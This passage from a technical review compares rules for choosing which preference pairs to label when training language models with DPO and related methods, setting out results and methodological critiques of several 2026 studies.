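In the four-answer example, double reverse Thompson sampling always compares A or B with C or D. With k = 1, DeltaUCB compares B with C or D, because B's range reaches up to 2.05 and theirs reach down to −4. These comparisons don't help decide which answer to show, but each gives the language model a clear example of a good answer and a bad one.

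The table shows the judge's average scores for the selected answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gains from training on them. The benchmark gain is the average improvement on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. RewardBench 2 tests the reward model. All these tests are scored from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Benchmark gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
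|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 by the judge's scores | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

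Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers, as it was designed to. But usually both answers in a pair were excellent, and the language model learned little from the small difference between them. Infomax and double Thompson sampling also produced smaller benchmark gains than random selection on three other sets of prompts.

The new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, did much better. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either rule outperformed models trained on 60,000 comparisons chosen at random. Most of the average gain comes from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, the average gain is still higher for double reverse Thompson sampling (0.083) and DeltaUCB (0.067) than for random choice (0.036).

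The evidence that double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB improve reward models is weaker than the evidence that they raise benchmark scores. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, double reverse Thompson sampling averaged gains of +0.114 on the benchmarks and +0.277 on RewardBench 2, and DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 and +0.282. The benchmark gains were still more than twice those of random choice, but the RewardBench 2 gains were about the same as the +0.278 from random choice. Tuning may have inflated the original figures, because Melikidze and colleagues searched a grid of 12 settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept the one that did best on the same tests.

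It's also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contribute. The rule in the table's last row always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and treats the larger model's answer as better. It uses no labels and no posterior, yet it had the highest benchmark gain. A more direct check would pair the answers with the highest and lowest mean rewards under the same ensemble, without sampling or confidence ranges. Melikidze and colleagues don't report this check, so the large quality gaps between paired answers may explain most of the success.

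### A test without a posterior

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active selection rule with online DPO, in which the language model trains on comparisons of its own current responses. The tests used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Reward models and GPT-5 models of several sizes acted as judges.

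The rule has two steps:

1. Keep the prompts for which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that it assigns low probability to each response it generates.
2. Among those prompts, choose the pairs of responses with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many possible poems, even if the reward model already predicts well which ones people prefer. The implicit reward is a point estimate, and it is 0 for every response until training changes the language model, so the second step has no information to use at first.

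Random choice had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge. For example, when GPT-5 mini judged a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmlessness, the win rates were 85% for random choice and 66% for the active rule. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no benefit over random choice in online DPO.

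Their results are good evidence against this rule, but they don't test selection by posterior disagreement. Oh and colleagues list the use of a single rule and the size of the models as limitations.

The active rule sometimes prevented training from damaging the language model. On the harmlessness task, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a safety reward model as judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random choice but didn't fall with the active rule. The standard deviation across the three runs with random choice was 15.9 points, so the average drop probably reflects a collapse in one of them. On general instructions with a Llama model, however, a similar collapse occurred with the active rule but not with random choice.

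### Choosing which prompts to label

The studies above mostly choose between responses to a given prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also chooses which prompts to label. For each prompt, the current language model generates 20 responses, and each ensemble member votes for the one it scores highest. The entropy of the votes is 0 if all members agree, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses.

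In each batch, the program finds the threshold that best separates high entropies from low ones. For each prompt above the threshold, it chooses a pair by SEA's rule for paid annotators and sends it to the labeller. For each of the other prompts, it chooses the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as a synthetic label. The language model trains on the synthetic labels, but the ensemble does not, because it would then train on its own errors.

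The next table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of labels each system used. Ordinary online DPO compares two random responses per prompt.

| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

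AERO matched or beat online DPO with about half the labels. But it also uses synthetic labels and picks from more responses, so this result doesn't show that the gain comes from using uncertainty.

Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a control on the 1-billion-parameter model, sending the same share of prompts to the labeller but choosing them at random, with everything else unchanged. Choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels, and a better overall curve in all three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, disagreement would still give the better curve in all three pairs one time in eight.

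This is a fairly clean test, but its result has two possible explanations. Labels may be more informative where the ensemble's members disagree. Or random assignment may do worse because it gives some of the most uncertain prompts synthetic labels, which are more likely to be wrong for those prompts. Leaving unlabelled prompts out of training in both versions would separate the two effects. The test also lacked the noise of human choices, because the labeller was a reward model that always chose the response it scored higher.

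### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, and researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| The available responses | one rule, tested with four sets of source models |
| The way the language model learns from the labels | the same rules, tested with three training methods |
| The measure of success | the same datasets, scored in two ways |
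| The formula called infomax | none |

The effect of the available responses is clearest for double reverse Thompson sampling, which evidently needs some bad answers to choose from. Its benchmark gain was 0.112 when Melikidze and colleagues used all 30 source models, 0.017 with only the 15 largest, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest.

They didn't repeat this test with infomax, but their data suggest that it has a different problem with a mixed pool. Infomax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality varies a lot and is therefore hard to predict. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, all the responses came from the model in training, so infomax couldn't use labels on much weaker models. The pool's effect on infomax is an inference, since nobody has run the same infomax rule on both kinds of pool.

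Oh and colleagues suggest instead, also without testing it, that a modern model's own responses are so informative that random pairs are good enough. This can't be a general explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also used the current model's responses and still report a large gain from using uncertainty.

The training method matters because a pair that is informative about the reward isn't necessarily a good training example. DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where m is proportional to how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. At the start of training, m is 0 for every pair, so DPO gives every pair the same weight, whether the preferred answer is excellent and the other terrible or the two are almost equally good. In the second case, much of what the language model learns is an accidental difference between the answers.

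Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by using different pairs for different purposes. The rater compares the infomax pair, which gives the reward model an informative comparison to train on. The language model trains on that pair too, but also on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which provide a large quality gap.

Melikidze and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing DPO with IPO and SimPO, two methods that also train directly on comparisons but use other loss functions. These are the benchmark gains:

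| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Random choice did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO. Double reverse Thompson sampling beat it by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The last difference is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Double Thompson sampling also caught up with random choice under IPO. So part of the conflict comes from DPO itself, although infomax did badly with all three methods. Nobody has fit a reward model to the infomax dataset and then trained the language model against it, which would be the most relevant experiment.

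The ranking of selection methods can also reverse depending on how success is measured. In Melikidze and colleagues' main results, infomax scored below random choice on the benchmarks but 0.019 above it on RewardBench 2, just under the 0.02 difference that they treat as significant. Pairing answers from a large and a small Qwen model produced the largest benchmark gain but by far the worst reward model.

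Win rates have another problem when the same judge supplies both the labels and the final score, as in the main results of Asghari and colleagues and Oh and colleagues. A selection rule that helps the language model learn the judge's preferences quickly will look efficient even if those preferences include errors. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the Gemma model ended up giving an empty response to all 16 sample prompts while its win rate rose above 70%. The examples from Asghari and colleagues show no sign of such a collapse, but the paper doesn't report scores from an independent judge. None of these four 2026 studies collected new choices from people.

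### Two formulas called infomax

Asghari and colleagues' infomax score is a variance, but Melikidze and colleagues use the same name for the width of a confidence interval. If two answers have mean rewards μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, their score is

σ(μ₁ − μ₂ + k(s₁ + s₂)) − σ(μ₁ − μ₂ − k(s₁ + s₂)).

Like the intervals in *RewardUQ*, this formula ignores the correlation between the two rewards. The variance formula takes it into account.

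Suppose the ensemble gives two nearly identical answers rewards of 0 ± 1 that always rise and fall together. Two quite different answers to the same prompt have independent rewards of 0 ± 0.5. With k = 1, the scores are:

| Pair | Interval width | Variance of the choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical answers, very uncertain rewards | 0.76 | 0 |
| Different answers, less uncertain rewards | 0.46 | 0.025 |

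The interval formula picks the nearly identical answers, although a label for them would reveal almost nothing. The variance formula picks the different ones.

This could help explain why infomax did so badly in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment. If the ensemble is unsure about weak models' answers in general, the rewards it gives those answers may be highly correlated, and the interval formula would overestimate how much a comparison between them could reveal. This is an inference from the formulas, and testing it would require applying both to the same ensemble and answers.

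The experiment's version of Thompson sampling has a similar weakness. It draws each answer's reward separately and uniformly from its range, rather than using an ensemble member as a posterior sample, so it also ignores correlations. With k = 1, the setting Melikidze and colleagues chose, the draws also have only 58% of the ensemble's standard deviation, so the rule explores less. Its poor result is therefore weaker evidence against double Thompson sampling with proper posterior samples. Double reverse Thompson sampling worked well with the same shortcut, probably because very good and very bad answers are easy to tell apart without exact correlations.

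### The cost of selection

Oh and colleagues report that a full training cycle took 20 times as long with their active rule as with random choice, 181 seconds against 9. The cycle includes generating candidates, choosing pairs and updating the language model, so these times don't measure the selection formula alone. The active rule has to generate and score a pool of responses, most of which it never uses.

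Melikidze and colleagues also used more compute to generate responses than to select pairs. Answering all the prompts with 30 models took about 600 GPU-hours, while updating the ensemble and selecting the pairs took 32. Judging took another 600, but only because every answer was scored in advance to compare many selection rules. In normal use, the judge would score only the two selected answers for each prompt.

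Uncertainty estimates add little computation to a system that already generates many responses. Both of Asghari and colleagues' online systems generate 16 responses per prompt, and the ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's parameters.

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much a label costs. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two video clips. For comparing summaries, Gleave and Irving assume five minutes, which makes 100,000 comparisons more than four years of full-time work. A rule that halves the number of labels needed saves one label for each one it selects. At five minutes per label, this saving would justify Oh and colleagues' extra three minutes of GPU time per cycle even if a cycle produced only one label, provided that an hour of GPU time costs no more than an hour of an annotator's time. At four seconds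 per label and equal hourly costs, a cycle would have to produce more than 40 labels to break even.
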